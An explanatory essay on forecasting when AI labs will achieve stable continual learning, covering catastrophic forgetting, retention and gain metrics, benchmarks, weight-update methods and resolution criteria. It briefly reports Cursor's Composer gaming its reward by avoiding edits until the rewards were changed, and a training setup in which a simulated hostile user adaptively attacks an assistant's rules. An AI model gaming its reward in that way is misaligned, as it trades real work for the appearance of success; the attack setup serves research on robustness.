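# Forecasting when frontier AI labs will have a stable continual-learning method

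## Continual learning and the basic terms of forecasting

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills from experience over time while keeping the old ones. People do this throughout their lives, but the neural networks behind today's AI systems mostly cannot. They learn during a training period that ends before the public uses them, and further training tends to damage what they already know. Researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. Predictions of when the leading AI companies, often called frontier labs, will solve it range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Judging these predictions requires some understanding of how the systems learn and a few forecasting terms.

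### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. The network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that the weights start out random. Training then adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs a vast body of text through the network, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode grammar, facts and many skills.

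Post-training follows pretraining. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers. One or more rounds of reinforcement learning come next, in which the model produces answers, human raters or an automatic check score them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored highly.

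The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, nothing a user types changes the weights. Developers do this partly because they test the model for safety before release. A column in the newspaper Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (October 2026), points out that if the weights kept changing, test results would apply only to the model as it was on the day of the test. Another worry is abuse, since hostile users could easily teach racism to a model that updated on every piece of feedback, as Transformer notes. Even friendly users would probably make the model lose its original training after enough updates.

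### Catastrophic forgetting

That last danger first appeared in a small network learning simple sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 additions that involve a two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

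Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network's weights are trained on new material. McCloskey and Cohen named the effect catastrophic interference, but "catastrophic forgetting" is now more common. The word "catastrophic" distinguishes it from the more gradual forgetting seen in people. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually.

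This happens because a network spreads each fact, such as 4+1=5, over many weights, and uses each weight for many facts. When training moves from the ones to the twos, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the twos. Since the ones no longer appear, it doesn't correct changes that ruin them. French pictures all possible settings of the weights as a landscape. New training moves the network from a spot that works for the first task to one that works for the second, and in places the landscape has cliffs, where even a short step wipes out earlier learning. The problem is hard to design away because the same sharing of weights lets a network generalise to examples it has not seen.

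How much a network appears to have forgotten can depend on the test. Some networks that fail every question on the old material relearn it very quickly, which suggests that they retained part of it, though French adds that later work also found deeper losses. Large language models show both kinds of loss. Hou and colleagues cite one study in which reasoning and reading comprehension declined as fine-tuning continued, with greater declines in larger models within the range of 1 to 7 billion weights, and another that traced part of such losses to a recoverable disturbance.

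The addition example illustrates a more general trade-off between stability, the ability to keep the old, and plasticity, the ability to take in the new. A frozen model is perfectly stable but has no plasticity in its weights, and McCloskey and Cohen's network was at the opposite extreme. Most remedies gain some of one by giving up some of the other. Developers can replay old examples alongside the new ones, which requires keeping the old data and processing it again. They can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but this leaves less room for new ones. They can also add fresh weights for each task, but then the network keeps growing. French's early remedy made fewer units respond to each input, so that memories overlapped less. It reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn, but networks of this type generalised worse.

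Replay works well enough that labs need not retrain from scratch for each new model. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe that mixes a small share of old text into the new and keeps forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights. Transformer therefore overstates how much old data is needed when it describes updating as retraining on everything old plus everything new. But with this recipe, engineers still choose the data and run each update as a project. Learning from whatever happens while the model is in use is harder. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still found, 35 years after the addition experiment, that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn continually.

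### Three ways to improve after release

Current chatbots pick things up mostly by in-context learning, which means using information in the model's current input without changing its weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, gives an example from writing essays with a model. The model's first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites one and shows it the result, its next suggestion is good. What the model picked up about his taste is lost when the session ends.

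A longer input postpones that loss, and by early 2026 several models could take in one to two million tokens at once. But longer inputs need more memory. In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates that each token in the input of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, occupies 320 kilobytes of working memory. The model's weights have room for only about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on, some 35 million times less. Because the input stores experience in so much detail, a system cannot keep adding to it for years.

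External memory gets around the limit by storing material in notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its input. When a chatbot recalls a user's profession from last month, software has fetched a stored note and added it to the input of an unchanged model. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (August 2026) says that almost all learning after release now works this way, often clumsily, and that Claude's memory brings irrelevant facts about the user into its answers. Notes work well for facts and written procedures but less well for anything that is hard to put into words, and even in programming they leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming tool, would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of the session didn't include the reason for it.

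The third route is to update the weights themselves. The model can then use a lesson without looking it up and combine it with everything else it has learned. But updating the weights risks making the model forget earlier lessons, and it takes a lot of data. Patel's 2026 essay gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns which suggestions they accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day and can learn this same thing from all of them. One person or company produces far too little data for this method. Researchers hope to get more out of that data with on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to make the same predictions without a long session in its input as it makes with the session included. If this worked reliably, the model could store what it learned one day in its weights by the next.

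Hou and colleagues count both weight updates and external memory as continual learning. Their test for learning after release is whether the system stays changed after handling a query. In-context learning alone fails this test because nothing remains when the session ends. If stored notes count, some continual learning already exists and there is little left to forecast. The disputed dates are mostly for weight updates.

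### Why the date matters

Patel's June 2025 essay made the economic argument prominent. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, which tidied transcripts, picked out clips and helped with essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He thought they fell short because they don't learn on the job, rather than because they lack intelligence. A human employee becomes valuable by building up context, examining failures and picking up small improvements, whereas a model starts each session with the abilities it had at release, and the user can only write better instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

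Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that even if progress stalled, companies would automate white-collar work within about five years, because they could collect training data for each task. The two disagree about whether a job is the sum of its tasks. Patel thinks a model could do most of a job's tasks passably and still be useless as an employee. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that the labs' spending fits his view, because it supports a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills like using a web browser or Excel. He thinks this approach makes no sense if a human-like learner is close.

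With continual learning, copies of a model could work in thousands of firms and pool what they learn, whereas human workers each have to learn separately. In effect, one AI would be learning every job at once. Patel therefore expected the value of AI to jump suddenly when continual learning arrives, after a period of flawed early versions.

Others thought Patel had given too much weight to one missing ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet packaged it conveniently. For most useful work, he thought other weaknesses held the models back. He also saw the difference between model and human learning as one of degree, since models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but were improving at both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,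 in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, answered that Patel's hundred hours were very little compared with the effort companies could put into better tools around the same models. Patel himself raises another objection in his 2026 essay, that a model's weights might never need to change if its input could hold six months of work.

Patel's evidence in 2025 was thin, since it came from one person's experience with that spring's models, and his figure of a quarter was a judgement he hadn't calculated. He has kept the core of his claim despite much progress since. In November, Patel (2026) remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". His view of the timing has changed much more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from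 the same month, he expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI research, like mathematics, has many results a machine can check, so AIs could soon do the research themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that a shortage of training data from real jobs would slow such a process without stopping it. The gap could therefore be as serious as Patel said in 2025 and still close well before 2032, the year he gave even odds at the time.

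### The vocabulary of a forecast

A kitchen renovation can illustrate the terms behind a forecast such as "even odds by 2032". Suppose a couple wants to know when the builders will finish their new kitchen, and they find twenty households in town that had similar work done. Those twenty are their reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the present one. Builders finished two of the kitchens in the first month, eight in the second, five in the third and one in the fourth. The other four took longer. The base rate is how often, or how soon, the event happened in the reference class. Here, half the kitchens were ready within two months.

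If the couple knows nothing more, the end of the second month is also their median date, the date by which they think the kitchen has a 50% chance of being finished. Half of such jobs took longer than that, and one in five took more than four months, so the couple should not treat the median as a deadline.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Ten kitchens were unfinished at the start of the third month, and five were finished during it, so the hazard was 50%. Only one of the remaining five was finished in the fourth month, so the hazard fell to 20%. The easy jobs were done by then, and the rest had problems such as a missing electrician or a cracked pipe. Having already waited three months therefore does not make a couple more likely to get their kitchen in the next month. Patel expects the hazard to fall in a similar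 way for AI that matches people across the board. He argues that the growth in computing power behind recent progress cannot continue past about 2030, so if the breakthrough has not come by then, its chance in each later year drops. A hazard can also rise, for instance when a second team of builders joins the work.

The couple might instead estimate from the details of their own job. The cabinets need a week, the tiling three days and the wiring two, so they should be cooking in under three weeks. Forecasters call this the inside view, and they call reasoning from similar cases, such as the neighbours' jobs, the outside view. The couple's list leaves out whatever they failed to think of, while the neighbours' finishing times already include such surprises. But those times don't account for the couple already having their cabinets in the garage.

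Patel used both views in 2025. He reasoned from cases when he noted that about two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, although the idea behind o1 looks simple in hindsight. He reasoned from details when he wrote that he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied from the details alone. He argued that once AIs outdo human programmers, research will speed up, and a method that feels years away could arrive within the same year. Neither of them had many similar past cases to count, so a forecast depends heavily on which past research problems the forecaster accepts as comparable.

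## What current systems can learn after release, and how it is measured

A project that is already partly done will probably finish sooner than the records of similar projects suggest. To adjust a forecast for continual learning in this way, a forecaster has to know how much of the work researchers have finished. That takes at least two measurements, one of how much a system retains of what it knew and one of how much it learns from experience, because it can fail at either.

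### Backward transfer

Backward transfer measures loss. It is the average change in a model's scores on old tasks after it has learned new ones. Suppose a model trains on *T* tasks in order, and *R*<sub>j,i</sub> stands for its score on task *i* just after training on task *j*. Then

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

For every task except the last, the formula takes the score at the very end and subtracts the score the model had right after learning that task. Say a model learns to translate Danish, then to answer tax questions, then to solve chess puzzles, with these results:

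| | Danish | Tax | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on Danish | 70 | | |
| After training on tax | 74 | 80 | |
| After training on chess | 60 | 76 | 65 |

The model's Danish score ends 10 points lower than it was just after the model learned Danish, and its tax score ends 4 points lower than it was just after the model learned tax. Backward transfer is the average change, −7 points. Zero would mean no loss on average, and a positive figure would mean that later training had improved earlier skills on average.

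Researchers measure forgetting in different ways. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) measures it from the best score the model ever reached on a task. The Danish score peaked at 74 after the tax training, so the Danish loss becomes 14 points and the average loss becomes 9. Other researchers use the relative change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On that scale, −0.1 means perplexity on the old material rose by 10%. Figures from different papers can therefore seldom be compared directly.

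A good backward transfer score doesn't show that a model has learned anything. A frozen model gets a perfect zero because it never changes, so researchers also need to measure what the model gained. Fallah and colleagues use forward transfer, which they define as the average score on tasks the model has not trained on yet. Backward transfer also covers only the tasks in the training sequence. If the model in the example had lost its arithmetic while studying chess, the −7 would not reflect that loss.

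### Gain from experience

Backward transfer is a suitable measure for models whose weights change in separate rounds of training. Today's products mostly learn through their input and stored notes, and for them it matters more whether earlier work improves later work. Scores can rise because the later problems are easier, and they can be high because the model already knew the answers, so neither a rising score nor a high one is enough to show that earlier work helped.

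Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, get around this by running each system twice on the same problems. In one run the system keeps everything it has seen so far. In the other, the testers reset it before each problem. The gain is the first score minus the second. Because the tasks have different scoring scales, they then divide the gain by the room for improvement:

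$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score when reset}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score when reset}}$$

A system that scores 0.2 when reset and 0.6 with experience, on a task where the best possible score is 1, has gained 0.4 of a possible 0.8, or 50%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work: fixing bugs in a codebase, mapping radio transmitters, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. The tasks come in sequences, which range from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that no model could know from its training. In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other product groups. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries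 per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused, so a system that remembers the layout can score higher. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so the system also has to notice that part of what it learned is no longer true. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

The best system in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its input, captured 25.4% of the available gain, and GPT-5.4 used the same way captured 20.1%. Dedicated memory systems mostly did worse. Sonnet with a notepad it maintained reached 18.2%. ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after every problem, reached 8.6% with GPT-5.4. It was also the most expensive system tested, at about $63 a run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with just its history in its input.

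The paper slightly overstates its main claim, that plain in-context learning beats memory systems. Mem0, which automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for each step, tied with plain in-context learning on gain when both used GPT-5.4, although its raw scores were lower. Mem0 leads on gain, 0.224 to 0.189, on the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, where the figures differ somewhat from the paper's.

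Gain can also mislead, because a poor reset run inflates it. In the database task, the reset system often scored zero, and much of the measured gain came from those failures. Sonnet with its notepad gained 18.2%, yet its raw score was barely above that of GPT-5.4 with no experience. The top system clearly improved at sales forecasting and radio mapping but showed little gain in poker, bug fixing or the patient studies. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep relying on an early wrong assumption after feedback had contradicted it.

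These sequences are short enough that most of a system's history fits in its input, which favours the simplest method. A year of office work would not fit. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes a model's weights, so their 25% measures how well models use their own records. It is weak evidence about how far off a working method for updating weights might be.

### Results for newer models

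In late November 2026 the leaderboard's newest entry was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, although Snorkel AI already listed Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. Tests with different designs have covered somewhat newer models, and their results are more favourable to memory.

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays, with and without memory. The questions came from the *MetaClaw* (2026) benchmark, in which an assistant gets 10 to 15 questions a day under office rules that change as users give feedback. Memory helped every model. In Claude Code, the built-in memory raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points, with an average gain of about 13. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 48.6% without memory, 60.4% with the built-in memory, and 74.0% with an added memory system called Hindsight. But added systems did not reliably beat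 the built-in one, and the best one varied by model.

Results differ when the system has to learn a skill. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) a series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while the other started afresh. After a quarter of the time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced copies were still ahead. The most recent models tested, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, finished slightly lower with experience than without it. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences at the deadline mean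 little, but all five agents showed the early lead.

Qin and colleagues also controlled what the agents remembered, giving them relevant lessons, shuffled lessons or none. Relevant lessons changed where an agent started and what it tried, but did not consistently improve its final result. Qin and colleagues cite a similar warning that keeping experience does not always help, from Shu and colleagues' AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark with sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks.

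Current systems may be good at keeping information but much worse at turning it into ability, which would explain the results of both studies. An office rule is useful as soon as the assistant reads it, while a lesson about how to run experiments helps an agent skip early trial and error but leaves it at about the same final level as it would reach without the lesson. This matches Patel's complaint about his podcast tools, though the tests cover hours of work and his complaint was about months.

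The largest of the new tests, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), doesn't separate learning from existing ability. It has 120 professional tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. The best of 17 setups, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Failing one assignment forfeits the rest of the sequence, and the score counts completed work instead of improvement, so a more capable model would score higher even if it learned nothing during the task.

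### How the main weight-update methods work

The models' weights stayed fixed during use in all the tests above. Researchers have developed several families of methods for changing the weights and have tested them on much smaller models.

Hou and colleagues describe a recipe for models of up to 10 billion weights that combines replay of old examples with a change in step size. Training normally reduces the step size towards the end. The recipe raises it again when new text arrives, because otherwise the model would learn the new text very slowly. The evidence is thinner for a stream of small lessons from users than for large bodies of prepared text.

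**Limits on weight movement** protect old knowledge without old data. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight, θ<sub>i</sub>* is its value after the old tasks, and *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. λ sets how strict the protection is. The penalty for moving a weight grows with its importance to the old tasks, so unimportant weights can move freely.

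Related methods try to steer each update in a direction that earlier updates did not use. The most striking figures come from *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026), which describes an addition to a standard language model that prevents training on one subject from disturbing training on another, without replay or a penalty. Ganguli first trained an ordinary model of 8 billion weights on prose, then Python code, then mathematics. When asked to continue a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence, that model started writing Python. With TFGN attached to a pretrained model, backward transfer over the same three subjects was −0.007, meaning that perplexity rose by less than 1%.

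That figure has no proper comparison, because the ordinary model started from random weights. When both models started from random weights, backward transfer was −0.095 with TFGN and −0.374 without it, though the ordinary model trained on half as much text per subject. A smaller version, with about 740 million weights, scored −0.083 across six subjects, compared with −1.170 for ordinary training. Ganguli is a single independent researcher and keeps the mechanism secret, so other groups can't easily check the results. The results deserve some weight in a forecast, but less than results from an open method that several labs had reproduced.

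**Small add-on weight sets** leave the original model unchanged. The standard method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In a model with 8 billion weights, a typical table of weights might measure 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA freezes that table and trains two thin ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as the original table, and the model adds the two together. The thin tables hold only about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original, so training them takes fewer resources but can't change the model as freely.

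CLaaS uses LoRA in a setting close to real use. An assistant must follow several complicated rules while another model, playing a hostile user, tries to get it to break them and adapts its attacks over time. The system stores each conversation with a score. A background process trains the LoRA weights on the stored conversations and loads the updated weights into the working assistant. It reuses each conversation for a limited number of updates, because conversations from a much older version of the assistant make training unstable.

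After training on 100 such scenarios, an assistant built on Qwen3-8B, an open model, resisted 75.2% of attacks, compared with 27.2% before training and 24.1% when it was instead given past examples in its input. Forgetting across the five blocks of scenarios was 4.2 points with weight updates and 8.9 with examples in the input. In this test by Fallah and colleagues, changing the weights clearly beat in-context learning. But all 100 scenarios exercise one skill, and the forgetting score covers only earlier scenarios of the same type, so it doesn't measure whether the assistant became worse at other tasks, such as writing code.

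Nested Learning, a proposal from Google Research, uses **layers that update at different speeds**, and a model called Hope was built to demonstrate it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the design as a middle ground between a model's input, which leaves no trace afterwards, and its frozen weights. Between these, Hope has a chain of blocks that keep learning during use. Each block holds its weights fixed while it processes a stretch of text, then applies the accumulated corrections in one step. Fast blocks update after short stretches and slow blocks after long ones. New material changes the fast blocks first and can gradually reach the slower ones, which change too little to lose much of what they have already learned.

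In the most relevant experiment, the Google researchers put such blocks into a Llama model with 8 billion weights and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its input. The ordinary model lost most of its ability in Manchu after learning Kalamang, while the version with blocks updating at three speeds kept nearly all of it. However, the experiment covered only two languages, and the largest version of the full Hope design had 1.3 billion weights. Hope also still did worse than ordinary models on some tests of retrieving details from the input. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's news site that spreading updates over several timescales seems to reduce forgetting, but that the results do not resolve it.

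**On-policy reinforcement learning** trains a model on answers it wrote itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers that someone else wrote, which may be unlike anything it would produce. On-policy updates change the model's behavior less, and Hou and colleagues link this to less forgetting.

The results in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) seem to strongly support the view that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The team fine-tuned two models of about 3 billion weights on four areas of mathematics in turn. The Qwen model's scores on earlier areas fell by an average of 42.4 points from their peak, leaving it worse at the mathematics it had studied than it was before training. Its score on a separate test of school word problems dropped from 63% to below 8%. When the same models learned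 three practical tasks by reinforcement learning (household chores in a text game, online shopping and web search), each lost about 1.5 points, and their word-problem scores barely changed.

The two series used different tasks, so the contrast may come as much from the tasks as from the method. The Llama model lost only 4.4 points after the same fine-tuning on the same mathematics, so the choice of model alone can make a tenfold difference. Liu and colleagues also cut the Qwen loss to 7.1 points with supervised fine-tuning by rewriting each new problem as an instance of a general procedure, such as isolating a variable and checking the result. Reinforcement learning probably does cause less forgetting, but how the training material is prepared seems to matter at least as much.

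**Continual backpropagation** deals mainly with the opposite problem, in which a network can lose the ability to learn anything new after very long training, even if it has no old knowledge to preserve. The method, from Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta, finds the units that contribute least and regularly resets a small share of them to random weights, so that the network always has some spare capacity. The group developed it on image classifiers and simulated robots, which use far smaller networks than a language model does. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has since started a company called Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the method. Resetting the least useful units does not by itself stop new training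 from overwriting the useful ones, so this is a claim about what further work could achieve.

### Writing facts into weights one at a time

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, July 2026) shows in detail what goes wrong over a longer sequence of updates. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA add-on and merged it permanently into the model, then trained the next fact from the changed weights without replaying earlier ones.

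One study compared training a model repeatedly on the same sentence in two formats with training it on 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The model was then tested on new questions, some asking for the fact itself and others requiring it to use the fact. For example, if asked how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, a good answer is to cool it. Strict marking required the right conclusion, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that just stated the fact. After learning a single fact, the model trained by repetition scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking, because it could recite the fact but often failed to apply it. With varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

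By the end of the sequence, the model taught by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts, while the model taught with varied examples correctly answered 46%. In a repeat with a different set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

The next experiment separated two possible explanations. Varied teaching might make a fact sturdier, or it might make the lessons that follow less destructive. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact by either method and then ten more facts by either method:

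| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts by repetition | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages show how often the model answered questions about the first fact correctly at the end. How the model had learned that fact made no clear difference, but the style of the later lessons changed the result about fivefold. The later lessons therefore caused most of the forgetting in this experiment. This is encouraging because engineers control how later lessons are taught and can have another model write the variations, as O'Neill and colleagues did. But the experiment did not equalise how far the weights moved, and repeating one sentence moves them further, so the benefit of variation may come partly from smaller weight changes.

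The model taught by repetition still held some knowledge of facts it could no longer answer any question about. It rated the original sentences as more probable than it had before learning them, and about 69% of the original increase remained. More than two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The old facts seem to have remained in the model with newer ones interfering, much as in the networks in French's review, which relearned old material very quickly. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover these facts.

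They also tried the remedies that other researchers recommend. Steering each LoRA update away from the directions of earlier ones cut the overlap between updates by more than half, but raised accuracy on the harder questions only from 44.4% to 46.7%. On-policy learning helped, but less than better training material did. A copy of the model with the fact in its input served as teacher. The student kept 27% to 31% of earlier facts when it trained on its own answers, compared with 13% when it trained on the teacher's. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on varied examples kept 46%.

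The most worrying result is that the model got worse at unrelated tasks. On 100 questions, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, its score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after the twenty lessons, even when the lessons used varied examples. It also became worse at using new facts supplied in its input. A lab would surely add replay, and a larger model might lose less ability, so the experiment is better read as a measure of how much plain methods damage a small model than as a limit on what careful engineering can do.

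### The distance to the method milestone

The achievement that most of the disputed dates refer to can be called the method milestone: a credible demonstration, on a frontier-scale model, of many successive weight updates that add abilities without material loss of old ones. The main results so far look like this:

| Approach | Largest model (weights) | Longest sequence at that size | What the model lost |
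|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (Hou and colleagues) | 10 billion | new bodies of text | close to nothing on the original text |
| TFGN (Ganguli) | about 9 billion | 3 subjects | perplexity up by 0.7% to 9.5% |
| LoRA from live feedback (Fallah and colleagues) | 8 billion | 100 scenarios of one kind | 4.2 points on earlier scenarios |
| Layers at different speeds (*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*) | 8 billion | 2 languages | little of the first language |
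| Reinforcement learning (Liu and colleagues) | about 3 billion | 3 tasks | 1.5 points on earlier tasks |
| Varied facts through LoRA (O'Neill and colleagues) | 4 billion | 20 facts | over half the answers on earlier facts, 19 points of general ability |

The largest open models have about a trillion weights, roughly a hundred times as many as any model in the table. It is unclear whether greater size will help, because larger models have more room for new material but forgot more in the fine-tuning study that Hou and colleagues cite.

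The short sequences are a more serious gap, because small losses compound. O'Neill and colleagues' model lost on average about 1.3% of its remaining general score with each new fact. If that rate continued, its score would fall from 81% to about 22% after a hundred facts. At a loss of 0.1% per fact, it would fall only to 73%. After three facts, the two scores would differ by only about 3 percentage points, which an ordinary benchmark could easily miss. Tests with two or three updates therefore can't show that a method is stable enough for daily use.

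Each experiment also meets only some of the milestone's requirements. The replay result meets those for scale and retention but depends on prepared text. CLaaS learns from use, over the longest sequence, but learns only one skill. Only some of the studies checked unrelated abilities, and those that did found that supervised fine-tuning could seriously damage them. None of the experiments combines varied teaching material, replay and on-policy learning on a large model over hundreds of different lessons, although each element has worked to some degree on its own. Combining them looks like an engineering project that a well-funded lab could attempt now, and the labs may know more than they have published. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems.

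## Writing a question that can be settled

In January 2026 Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. The year is almost over, and people could still disagree about whether he was right. Programming agents now consult notes from earlier projects, and one company retrains its coding model on users' reactions several times a day. Yet according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), companies still have to guide their models repeatedly, as they would new employees.

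A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. If they are careless, a correct forecast can be judged wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bettors who correctly predicted an event but lost on a technicality. "Solved" is an especially risky word here because it can refer to at least three events that could happen years apart.

### Three milestones

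The method milestone from the previous section is a research demonstration of lasting learning through many weight updates on a frontier-scale model. The model doesn't have to be available to the public.

A lab reaches the release milestone when it makes available to users a leading model whose weights update automatically and cumulatively from use. "Automatically" means that no engineer chooses the data or starts each round of training, and "cumulatively" means that each update builds on the one before. Cost, privacy or safety concerns could keep a lab from releasing a working method for a long time.

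The human-level milestone is an AI that learns a job from experience about as quickly and dependably as a capable person, whether it does so by updating its weights or by keeping notes. Patel's example in 2025 was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel and preferences as well as a human editor would. Later that year he argued that people underrate how many of the skills in most jobs are specific to one company. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, gave the publication Transformer a stricter list of requirements. The system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting old memories.

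These differences are large enough to change a forecast. One AI safety researcher gave a 40% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years, but about 65% if working prototypes counted, including ones too costly or unreliable for wide use.

### Hard cases

Definitions like these become less clear when someone applies them to a real product. Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is a good test because its weights already change with use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the result for lost abilities and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28%,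 and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

A lab would meet the release milestone if it retrained a leading general model this way every night without anyone having to choose the data or start each run. Automatic tests that block bad versions would be allowed. Composer does not qualify, because it specialises in code. It also shows why a question about a released model should cover months of use. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of its replies that included edits fell until Cursor changed the rewards.

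Retraining at longer intervals is harder to classify. WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes Trajectory, a company that retrains its customers' models as often as once a week. WIRED notes that critics could say this isn't true continual learning, because the models don't change between updates. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a similar objection to a lab that collects its users' successful sessions and trains them into a new model each month. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but requiring an update at least once a day excludes both cases and is easy to check.

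A separate add-on for each user can also count, because its weights help produce the answers. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that the startup Engram wants to go further and put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as well as an employee of several years does. An add-on could meet the release milestone if each update builds on the previous version, but not if the developer trains a new one from scratch each night.

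An agent can also write its own skill files, instructions it saves after solving a problem and reads the next time. This changes no weights, so it meets neither the method nor the release milestone, but an agent with good enough files could still meet the human-level one. The same goes for a product that Devotion AI Labs is developing, in which, according to Tech.eu, a second model learns how an organisation works and improves each prompt before it reaches a leading model. Even if the second model's weights change every day, the leading model remains frozen.

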